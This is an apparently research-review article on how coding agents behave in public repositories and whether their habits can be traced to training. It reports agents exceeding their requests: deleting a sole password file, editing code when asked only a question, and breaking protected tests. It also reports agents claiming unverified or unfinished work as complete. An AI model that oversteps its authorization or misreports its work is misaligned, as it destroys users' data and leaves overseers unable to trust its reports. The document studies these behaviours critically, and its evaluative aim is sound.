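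Researchers could try the same method on public pull requests, but they would have to rely on whatever tests the project and the agent had written. Goel and colleagues simulated this by undoing code blocks whenever those tests still passed without them. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. Afterward, 10.9% of the patches no longer solved the task.

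A patch also doesn't show whose idea an extra change was. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent questions the main agent's plan. One task was to add an option for writing tables in the astronomy library Astropy. Working alone, the main agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. When the second agent reviewed the plan, it asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The main agent then added a new `read()` function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed. The session log shows where the idea came from, but a repository would contain only the longer patch.

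### What happens when a user keeps asking for changes?

Agents sometimes make unnecessary edits because a user asks for them. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested whether agents would decline to improve code that was already good. A simulated user asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor a Java program ten times in a row, without ever saying what to improve. The 60 programs were 50 short textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. Across five models, the agent left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns (15%).

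Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first turn. On the algorithms, the models changed an average of 8 to 31 times the original number of lines before their first turn without an edit, or by the end if they edited in every turn. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but it started editing again when the requests continued and changed another 6.7 times the original number of lines. All the models added far more classes and functions than they removed.

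The paper also reports that Opus edited the student projects in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no edit was necessary. That figure is doubtful because the researchers found such statements by searching for phrases that were common in turns without edits. Across all models, the search matched 430 turns without edits and, based on the published precision of 0.72, about 167 turns with edits. Some of the 167 are probably real contradictions, but the search can't distinguish those from replies that could be reasonable, such as a statement that the rest of the code is already clean.

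The user in this experiment asked for every round of edits, so they don't count as unrequested changes. The results show that agents often comply with a request that has no value, at least when the user is as persistent as this one. Jiang and colleagues simulated a novice who can't tell when code is finished. In a repository, the same session might appear as ten refactoring commits, and a reader couldn't tell whether the agent or the user had kept it going.

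### Actions that nobody authorized

An agent can also exceed its task without leaving anything in the diff. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. They count an action as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's explicit or implied authorization.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, but .env.old is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. Developers normally keep password files out of the repository, so a real project's public history would not show that one had been deleted.

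The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action, for three models that the researchers tested in four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Every model overstepped least often in OpenHands, a harness that tends to ask before it continues. Sonnet overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so a rate from one harness is a poor guide to how the same model will act in another. The model also matters. Within Claude Code, Sonnet overstepped more than twice as often as MiniMax-M2.7.

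Qu and colleagues also tested the wording of the request, using 76 scenarios in two versions, one that stated what the agent was allowed to do and one that didn't. Without the statement, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet. The effect was much weaker in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also differed in other ways, at only 2.6 points for GLM-4.6. A person who checked 50 of the runs agreed with about three quarters of the benchmark's overeager verdicts, and all the errors were in one type of scenario.

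These scenarios are artificial, and an agent may act differently during real work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat and cut each one off partway. A language model then continued the conversation as the user, while the model under test played the agent. The model that played the user also rated the transcripts for realism, and it scored the continued sessions about the same as the originals.

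In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek made it and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

Some of these edits were minor. A person checked ten of the sessions and disagreed with the automated judge about three, where the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The ranking of the models depends on the scenario. Other scenarios gave the agent a chance to get around a restriction on its access, and each of the three models did worst in a different scenario.

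If a user keeps an edit like DeepSeek's, it enters the repository as an ordinary commit. An outsider would need to read the conversation to learn that the user had only asked a question.

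## Do agents describe their changes accurately?

Researchers can check an agent's description of its changes without seeing the user's prompt, because the description and the diff are published together. If an agent writes "adds tests for the parser" and the diff contains no tests, the description is wrong whatever the user asked for.

Comparing a description with the diff works best for statements about which files or functions changed. To check a statement about what the new code does, such as "fixes the crash", someone may have to run the program. If an agent writes "I ran all the tests", the diff doesn't show whether it did. Developers can also edit a description or write it themselves, so the agent isn't responsible for every error.

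### How one study scored 23,247 descriptions

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers closed agent pull requests from AIDev's popular subset. The researchers kept those in projects with an MIT or Apache licence and in the six most common types of task, which left 23,247. They gave each a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

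"Scope" measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. "File types" measures whether the pull request changed the kinds of file its description mentions, such as tests or documentation. "Task type" measures whether the description's wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A low score means the description and the diff don't match well.

To choose a cutoff, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.892). A cutoff of 0.61 worked best for finding the misaligned ones, so the study rates any pull request that scores below it as highly inconsistent.

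With these weights, a pull request that scores 0 on file types can't score more than 0.60 in total and always falls below the cutoff. But a pull request that changes the right kind of file and misdescribes the change can get a perfect score, because the formula doesn't compare the description with what the code does.

The study rated the descriptions of 406 pull requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the changes, but that figure is rough. The published error rates imply that 42 of the 600 labelled pull requests were misaligned, and that the score flagged 31, 23 of them correctly. It therefore missed 19 of the 569 it didn't flag. If these error rates held across the whole dataset, the true rate would be about 4.6%. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers spread their sample across score levels, which gives doubtful cases more weight than they have in the full data.

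### What was wrong with the descriptions

The researchers read 974 pull requests in total, including nearly all of the 406, and labelled 432 as partially aligned or misaligned. They sorted these into eight categories, three of which cover most cases:

- Phantom changes (45.4%, or about 196): the description includes changes that aren't in the diff.
- Understated scope (22.0%, or about 95): the description leaves out significant changes.
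- Placeholders (18.8%, or about 81): the text is generic or incomplete.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) contains a real example of a phantom change, though it comes from an agent's report on its work rather than a pull request. The agent reported "7 locations updated", including a tooltip on a button in a component called ProjectTrendChart. It had created a shared tooltip component and added an import and some explanatory metadata, but it hadn't put the tooltip on that button. The scoring formula above would probably miss this error, because the agent had changed the kinds of file one would expect from its report.

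Of the 339 inaccurate claims in that study, 45 (13.3%), including the one about the tooltip, misreported something the agent had done or observed, such as the result of a check. More of the claims (110, or 32.4%) overstated how complete the work was. For example, an agent might report that it had removed every instance of a problem when one remained.

### Unfinished drafts and outdated text

More than half of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests came from Copilot.

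| | Pull requests scored | Highly inconsistent | Merged, highly inconsistent | Merged, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

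The problems in the descriptions also differed by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's partially aligned and misaligned cases but at most 18.3% of Codex's. Codex's cases mostly involved placeholders and understated scope.

A Copilot pull request can contain a phantom change even if Copilot reported nothing false. Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts work, and until October 2025 the draft's first title was the user's prompt, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). If a user typed "Implement a CSV to Markdown converter in Rust" and the run failed before Copilot edited anything, the pull request would have a title about a converter and an empty diff. A researcher could reasonably label this a phantom change, although Copilot never reported building the converter.

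Descriptions could also go out of date. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) announced on 30 July that Copilot would now revise a pull request's title and description as it addressed feedback. The AIDev data end at about the same time, so nearly all of the Copilot pull requests in the study came before this change. If a reviewer asked for a different approach and Copilot adopted it, the description may still have covered the original plan.

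The researchers seem to have seen many unfinished drafts, since they advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", "[Failed]" or "I'm starting to work on it". They don't report how many of the phantom changes were in abandoned drafts, so it's unclear how much of Copilot's 8.7% reflects its workflow.

Other agents' runs fail too. Abujadallah and colleagues read rejected bug fixes, and the ones where the agent had broken down or reached a usage limit changed a median of zero lines. Some text in a description may not come from the model. For example, GitHub adds a warning to the description if Copilot's firewall blocks a request while the agent is working on an assigned issue.

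Some descriptions are wrong. One reviewer in Abujadallah and colleagues' sample complained that "this PR is not doing what it says". But a pull request's public page rarely shows whether the agent had evidence that its description was false.

### Merge rates and delays

Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions were highly inconsistent with their code changes, and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which had only 8 of its 234 highly inconsistent pull requests merged. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20.

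The association with merging remained significant when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This isn't evidence that reviewers rejected the work because of its description, since a failed run can leave both a misleading description and no changes worth merging.

Inconsistent pull requests that were merged took 3.5 times as long to merge as the others on average (55.8 hours against 16.0), but a few very slow merges account for much of the difference. The study's results for individual agents cover 112 of the 115 inconsistent merges and imply an average of about 34 hours, so the three missing merges must have averaged about 860 hours, or five weeks. The same results imply about 13 hours for the other pull requests, which lowers the ratio to about 2.7. Codex is the only agent with a statistically significant delay (38.6 hours against 5.7).

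Most of the extra 40 hours was probably spent waiting, though the paper describes them as wasted. Inconsistent pull requests averaged fewer reviews than the others (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64).

### Are people's descriptions more accurate?

The study has no human comparison group, so the 1.7% is not evidence that agents misdescribe their work more often than people do. Two other studies of AIDev compare agents with people, but they measure how similar texts are, not whether the statements in them are true.

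*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* compares descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. Agents scored slightly higher on all four measures of similarity. The median was 0.094 for agents and 0.068 for humans on a measure that counts shared words, and 0.938 and 0.935 on one based on CodeBERT, a language model trained on code.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* examines samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests. To score a commit message, the researchers had a model write its own message from the diff, then measured how similar the two messages were. Agents' messages scored higher than humans' (a median of 0.72 against 0.68). But agents' pull request descriptions matched their commit messages slightly less closely than humans' did (0.86 against 0.88). The researchers conclude that agents are good at describing individual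 commits and worse at summarizing a whole pull request.

#### Why similar text isn't the same as accurate text

These measures turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Texts with the same words or related meanings usually get a high similarity score, even if one contradicts the other. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, the researchers also removed the plus and minus signs that distinguish added lines from deleted ones before comparing the texts. As a result, the description "adds a time limit" gets the same score whether the diff adds the time limit or deletes it.

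The CodeBERT scores are also hard to interpret because nearly all are high. Half of the agent descriptions scored between 0.914 and 0.961. The study doesn't report scores for descriptions paired with unrelated diffs, so it's unclear how much lower a wrong description would score. It also covers only merged work, which would exclude most of the pull requests that the message-code study rated as highly inconsistent.

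That study tested text similarity as an alternative to its own formula. The similarity score flagged 60.0% of all pull requests as inconsistent, but only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

Comparing a description with commit messages has a different weakness. If an agent repeats the same false statement in both, they match well.

Description scores can also reflect writing style. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code and Copilot write long descriptions, while Codex uses headers and lists more often than the other agents. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, commit message length was the best predictor of a high-scoring pull request description. An agent could therefore score higher by writing more, without describing its changes more accurately.

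*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to check whether 2,823 commit messages stated both what changed and why. Overall, 70.4% did, ranging from 31.3% for Codex to 79.5% for Devin. The classifier checks only whether a reason is present, so a message that gives a false reason can still count as complete.

#### Using another model as the judge

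A language model can read the description and the code together, so it might detect contradictions that a similarity score misses. But it may also favor text that resembles its own. In one study, GPT-4o gave agents' commit messages a median score of 4 out of 10 and humans' messages a median of 2. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of bias could have affected the scores. They also asked GPT-4o to apply general criteria for good commit messages, so the scores don't measure accuracy alone.

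Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tested a model judge on the related question of whether a pull request contains evidence that somebody checked the change. They compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, matched by date and approximate size, on four kinds of evidence, from unit tests to signs that the change met its requirements. Their tool found that the human pull requests lacked each kind more often, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, although they had expected the agent ones to do so.

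The judge was unreliable. Dautovi and Wu had required its verdicts to match human labels at least 80% of the time, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two human raters also agreed only weakly with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.154), so their labels are a poor standard.

For unit tests, a fixed rule decided the result from the changed files and the repository's file list, so the wording of the description had no effect. On this measure, agents and humans did not clearly differ after adjustment for linked issues, included tests and size. Dautovi and Wu conclude that model judges partly measure how a pull request is presented.

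### Can anyone check that "all tests pass"?

Researchers could compare agents' statements about tests with the results of the project's automated checks. No published study seems to have done this for a large set of public pull requests, although the data exist. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) collected check results for 6,337 agent pull requests, each merged by the developer who had assigned the task. It counted the overall result as a success only if every check succeeded.

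That rule is too strict for testing an agent's statement, because the agent may have run a different set of tests and some checks don't run tests. In dotnet/runtime pull request 120619, for example, Copilot's statement that all tests passed would appear false under the rule because two of the 86 checks did not succeed.

Copilot's statement that it tested a change may be true even if the pull request has no matching check. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can run tests in its own temporary environment before it submits code, but the project's GitHub Actions checks don't start until someone approves them.

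To fairly check an agent's statement that it ran tests and they passed, researchers would need to find the version of the code that existed when the agent wrote the statement, and the checks that ran the same tests on that version. A failure would be good evidence against the statement, though some tests fail at random or only in certain environments. If the tests passed, that would show that they can pass, but not that the agent ran them.

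*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents, compares the builders' final reports with full records of what they did. In these tasks, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which said the work was complete, and none of the 21 in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished.

Six of the nine false reports were about newly built agents. In four of those, the coding agent reported that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version of the relevant code had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in two test cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. A diff would contain only the final file, so a reviewer could not have detected the error from the diff alone.

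Simpler checks need only the code. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents had reported in a live system, checking whether the code named in each report existed and whether the program called it. Four fixes failed the check, but in two of those cases the report gave the wrong location, so the fix may still have existed elsewhere. Ten cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but researchers could run the same check on thousands of public pull requests.

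## Can a habit seen in repositories be traced to the model's training?

Suppose merged agent pull requests weakened tests more often than human ones. Before attributing this habit to the model's training, researchers would have to show that it comes from the model rather than from the harness, the user or the project. That means showing that it is a disposition, a stable tendency that appears across tasks and settings.

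To trace a habit to a model's training, researchers would have to show which part of the training produced it. Everything a model does depends on its training in some sense, so a useful claim must be more specific, for example that rewarding the model for passing tests taught it to edit the tests.

### How the merged record can hide a habit

Several things stand between a model's disposition and a merged change:

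- The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools.
- Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, add the project's own rules.
- The user chooses the task, words the request and may edit the result.
- Somebody decides whether to submit the draft.
- A reviewer, if there is one, decides whether to merge it.

The harness, the instruction files and the request affect what the agent writes, and later edits and decisions affect how much of it outsiders see.

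The effect of those decisions is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the share of an agent's drafts that weaken a test. Users submit a share *s* of these drafts, and reviewers merge a share *m* of the ones submitted. For clean drafts, the corresponding shares are *S* and *M*. The share of merged changes that weaken a test is then

*d* × *s* × *m* / (*d* × *s* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × *S* × *M*).

Suppose that an agent weakens tests in 4% of its drafts. Users submit 50% of those and 90% of the clean ones, and reviewers merge 40% and 80% of what they receive. Out of 1,000 drafts:

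| | Weakens a test | Clean | Share that weakens a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 40 | 960 | 4.0% |
| Submitted | 20 | 864 | 2.3% |
| Merged | 8 | 691 | 1.1% |

The merged record shows little more than a quarter of the original rate, even though neither users nor reviewers were especially strict.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds among merged changes = odds among drafts × (*s* / *S*) × (*m* / *M*).

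When users discard agents' code, a habit looks more or less common in the repository only if they discard code with that habit at a different rate from other code. If users threw away half of all drafts at random, the share that weakens a test would stay the same. SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) reports that users deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote. That figure doesn't show how much of a habit these deletions hide, because it doesn't separate code with the habit from the rest.

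Unequal filtering can also make agents with the same habit look different, or hide a real difference between agents. Throughout the next table, users submit 90% of clean drafts and reviewers merge 80% of those submitted.

| | Drafts that weaken a test | Of those, submitted | Of those submitted, merged | Share of merged changes that weaken a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4% | 50% | 40% | 1.1% |
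| Agent B | 4% | 90% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Agent C | 8% | 30% | 32% | 1.1% |

Agents A and B weaken tests equally often, but weakened tests appear 3.5 times as often in B's merged work as in A's. Agent C weakens tests twice as often as A, yet the rate in their merged work is the same. Errors in identifying which work came from agents would distort these figures further.

The developer who submits a change sometimes also decides whether to merge it. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests by developers who used Claude Code. In 95% of them, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. For work like this, the merged record mostly reflects what one person was willing to keep.

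### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can change a model's habits even when it barely affects how many tasks the model solves. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the amount of text processed per solved task varied by a factor of 40. Each harness also had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. Someone who tested only one harness could easily have blamed the model for that pattern.

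*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) has an example closer to the habits discussed here. It recorded whether four models' changes broke protected tests over 58 chains of requests. GLM-5.3-Flash broke them in 26% of the chains in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness, and in 36% to 62% in the other harnesses.

The paper calls this a property of the model because GLM-5.3-Flash was the exception among the four models. But the rate more than doubled in one harness with no change to the model, so it's more accurate to call it a property of the model and harness together. The overeager actions that Qu and colleagues measured also depended heavily on the harness.

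Harnesses also change often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, looked at five open-source harnesses, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 successive releases of one, Qwen Code, on 50 benchmark tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved did not change significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. According to the paper, users who notice an agent getting worse after an update usually blame the model, even when only the harness has changed.

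### Project instructions

Most harnesses load AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and keep the text in the model's prompt throughout (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). A habit that appears in one project may therefore come from a written rule, such as Home Assistant's instruction to mock external services.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents follow these files by writing automated checks for instructions in real projects and running them on agents' commits. Of the 2,053 instructions they could test, agents followed 54.4% in every commit where the instruction applied and 37.3% in none of them.

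These figures are rough. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and when one of the researchers read 94 of the automated checks, only 71.3% tested what the instruction required. The study also doesn't measure how much the files influenced the agents. An agent may put tests in the right folder because an instruction says so, or because the other tests are already there. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without the instruction.

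Copilot's commits followed instructions more often than Claude Code's (an average of 66.0% against 52.2%). But Copilot often runs on Claude, so this comparison may partly be between the same models in two harnesses, with different users and projects. In *AgentLogs*, where nearly all sessions are Copilot's, 56.4% of sessions used a Claude model, 17.5% used a GPT model, and the model is unknown for 25.3%.

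### Devin's two profiles

Devin appears often in both pull requests and commits, so Khosravani and Mockus could compare its work across the two. They used the same classifier for both, based on labels such as "feat" and "fix" that many developers put at the start of a title or message.

| | Devin's pull requests | Devin's commits |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 45% | 21% |
| Fixes | 27% | 46% |

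Devin's pull requests mainly add features, while its commits mainly repair code, so a researcher who saw only one of the two would have described the agent differently depending on which it was. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that most of an agent's apparent specialty comes from how people deploy it. They suggest that people tend to give feature work to agents that open pull requests and maintenance to agents that commit directly.

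The result is a good reason not to infer a disposition from one channel. It's weaker evidence that deployment caused the difference, because the samples were not matched by repository, and a few busy repositories could dominate either one. Also, the pull requests end in July 2025 and the commits start in December 2025, so Devin's model and harness had probably changed in between.

Khosravani and Mockus argue that the reversal is too large to be a sampling artifact, but counting commits instead of pull requests could produce it. Suppose 100 pull requests consist of 45 features, 27 fixes and 28 other changes, and each starts with one commit of its own type. During testing and review, the agent adds 114 commits, of which 72 are fixes and 42 are neither features nor fixes. Features then make up 45 of the 214 commits (21%), and fixes make up 99 (46%).

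These match Devin's two profiles exactly, and both come from a single set of work with just over two commits per pull request. The census identifies Devin's commits by author, so its count can include commits that arrived through pull requests. A better comparison would separate those from direct commits and use the same repositories and months for both groups.

### Deletion avoidance

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to connect a pattern in code to training. It examines deletion avoidance, which it defines as a systematic tendency to keep code that a change should remove. The term describes the patches, not any intention behind them.

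For example, a developer fixes a bug by deleting an outdated assignment. A model given the same bug report adds an `if` statement for the reported case and moves the outdated assignment under `else`. Both fixes pass the tests, but the model's fix leaves the next person to work on the code with two paths to understand instead of one.

#### Comparing patches with developers' own

The researchers started with patches that five models had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all written in the OpenHands harness. For each task, they calculated

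deletion recall = developer's deleted lines that the model also deleted / all lines the developer deleted.

On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models usually found the right place. They edited the correct file for more than 92% of the deleted lines, and the correct function, class or module for 68% to 74%, but removed the exact line in only 45% to 52% of cases. (This last range is lower than the recall figures because it counts every line equally, so tasks with large deletions weigh more.)

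A language model then classified the strategies in 2,358 patches. Of the 1,703 that passed the tests, 29.0% kept the code the developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it.

The patches that Ebrahimi and colleagues describe as evidence from "the wild" are benchmark submissions, not pull requests from ordinary users. That helps with attribution, because the harness was the same and no user or reviewer had filtered the patches for quality, but they don't show how common the pattern is in merged work. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, agents deleted tests less often than people did, which is consistent with deletion avoidance but could have other causes.

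Keeping a line isn't necessarily a mistake either, because many bugs have more than one good fix.

#### Adding a check for removal

To find out whether the benchmark's tests were missing this, the researchers took 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the developer's fix. For each, they added a check that fails if a selected piece of the old code is still there. Four newer models each attempted every task once.

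Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests and 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check. About a third of the patches that passed the original tests had therefore kept the selected code.

The check reads the source text without running the program, so it fails a patch that keeps the old code even if the patch works. The drop of 21 percentage points therefore measures how often models leave the old code in place, not how often this causes harm.

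#### 200 real deletions

Ebrahimi and colleagues built a benchmark called CanItDelete to test deletion separately from finding the problem and writing new code, which a normal bug fix also requires. It uses 200 real edits that removed lines from a file and added none. The model receives the whole file and a short request for the deletion, and an automated checker compares the result with the original edit.

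Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. The weakest of the twelve models scored 18.0%. Overall, 69.8% of failures left in place some of the code that should have been deleted. The models would probably fail less often on everyday deletions, because the researchers chose the hardest edits, each with deletions in at least three separate places.

They also gave five of the models increasingly specific help:

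| Help given | Change in success compared with the basic request |
|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to delete the code and not work around it | −2.5 to +2.5 points |
| Also the functions or regions to edit | 0.0 to +7.0 points |
| Also the exact lines to delete | +19.1 points for Opus 4.8, +6.5 to +31.5 across all five |

In this experiment, an explicit instruction made almost no difference, while knowing the exact lines nearly eliminated incomplete deletion in four of the five models. This suggests that, at least for hard deletions, the models had trouble working out everything that had to go. The word "avoidance" implies instead that they could delete the code but preferred not to.

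Even when given the exact lines, some models removed or changed other things as well. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly for this reason.

#### Changing the training

Finally, the researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They used the same recipe for both, except that one version's data also included 12,821 examples of deletions, about 0.7% of the training text.

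| | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: correct | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: some required code left | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: all of it deleted, but another error | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified: solved | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Incomplete deletion fell by 13.9 points. About half of that drop was offset by more correct answers, and the other half by more edits that removed the required code but also damaged something else.

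This is the only step in the study that tests a change in training. It is good evidence that extra training data can reduce incomplete deletion in this model. But it doesn't show that a lack of such data caused the problem, just as a drug can relieve a symptom without the patient having lacked the drug. The habit could instead come from the text that models first learn from, since people also tend to overlook solutions that remove something, or from rewards for passing tests that never check for removal.

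It's also unclear which feature of the new examples helped. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated them with other models, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for single-file edits and MiniMax-M2.7 for 2,821 larger repairs. The small model may have learned general editing skills from these examples, which could explain part of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. A third version of the small model, trained on the same number of generated examples without the emphasis on deletion, would have tested this.

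The researchers trained each version once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. A model that gets 6.5% of these tasks right may also fail for different reasons than one that gets 79% right. The experiment therefore doesn't establish why Claude or GPT models leave code behind.

### Designs that could support stronger claims

Researchers could do more with public data to separate the model's influence from that of everything around it. Some of the necessary studies have begun, but most measure success rather than habits.

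#### Recording the model version

Claude Code usually names the model in its co-author line. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits with such lines from 185,517 authors and recorded the model where possible. The study is about the programming languages developers use, so it reports the models only as background. Researchers could use the same kind of data to compare how two models running in Claude Code change tests.

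These labels seem fairly reliable. Hua checked 200 pull requests, and the model named in the description matched the one in the commits in 96% to 99% of cases. A general label such as "opus" would be much less useful, because it can refer to different models on different days. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) points out that the "opus" setting in Claude Code automatically switches to the newest Opus model.

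Knowing which model version was used isn't enough to make a comparison between models fair. Developers may save an expensive model for difficult work, which may require more changes to existing tests.

#### Comparing the same developers before and after a model change

Hua's study avoids much of that problem. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Its users did not choose the timing, and most switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them through the suspension and compared them with a control group of 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

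This design is attractive because the two filter ratios in the odds formula are equal and cancel if the same people apply the same standards to both models' drafts. The odds ratio between the models in the merged record then equals the odds ratio in their drafts, even though both merged rates are lower than the draft rates. But the ratios won't cancel if developers check one model's work less carefully because they trust it more.

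The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer models and found no significant change in the merge rate (−0.9 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2) or in rates of failed automated checks.

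This isn't evidence that the models have the same habits. Before the upgrades, about 95% of the developers' pull requests were already being merged, so the rate had little room to rise. The study also didn't examine how the code affected tests or whether it went beyond the request.

Other changes around the time of an upgrade can also be mistaken for effects of the new model. After switching models, developers opened a larger share of their pull requests in their own repositories (74.5%, up from 64.3%). One upgrade coincided with a quality problem in the Claude Code harness that affected both the old and new models. A study of habits would therefore need to compare work within the same repository and record the harness version.

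The comparison would also need a lot of data. The five upgrades Hua examined include 15,442 pull requests, or about 1,540 on each side of an average upgrade. If 1.1% of merged changes weaken a test, a comparison of that size could reliably detect an increase to about 2.4%, but not a much smaller one. Pull requests by the same developer tend to resemble each other, so the smallest increase it could reliably detect would actually be larger.

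#### Looking at drafts before anyone filters them

Session logs can show agent changes that a user or reviewer later removed. AgentLogs is the most promising source because it includes failed sessions and links them to their pull requests. Researchers could compare how often agents weaken tests in sessions that led to a merge and in sessions that did not, to measure directly how users and reviewers filter this behavior.

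The logs also contain many sessions from different models on the same platform. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 25.9% of the sessions (about 165,000), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran 17.4% (about 111,000). No published study seems to have used these sessions to compare how often the two models weaken tests.

Such a comparison would still have to account for changes over time, because users moved from one model to the other while GitHub was updating the harness. The session records often leave out the project's instruction file, although researchers may be able to recover it from the repository's history. Users' requests would also differ between models unless researchers matched them.

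#### Repeating public tasks under control

The best way to remove those differences is to run the task again. Researchers would restore a repository to its state before a real change, give several models the original request, and run each model many times in several harnesses. They would keep every draft and judge it without knowing which model wrote it. A habit that one model shows across harnesses is probably a disposition of that model, while a habit that every model shows in only one harness probably comes from the harness.

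*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) uses a grid of this kind, with four models and two harnesses, to study whether agents reuse existing functions. Each request starts a new session, but the code from earlier requests remains, so the agent can also reuse or duplicate its own work.

A similar study of weakened tests would need many repositories, because the rate at which agents remove test oracles varies widely between projects. Old versions of a project can also be hard to build, and a model may have seen the published solution in training. Using recent tasks would reduce both problems. Repeating a single request also leaves out how real users answer questions and object to mistakes.

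#### From the model to its training

Even a perfect experiment comparing two finished models would only show that they behave differently. The models usually differ in size, training data and rewards all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference in behavior.

Testing whether a specific part of training caused a habit requires changing that part and keeping the rest the same. To study why a model weakens tests, for example, researchers could train two versions of it. They would grade the first version's work using the tests as the model left them, and restore the original tests before grading the second's. Both versions would then attempt the same public tasks in the same harness. If the first version weakened tests more often, and the result held across several training runs, that would be strong evidence that the reward had taught the habit.

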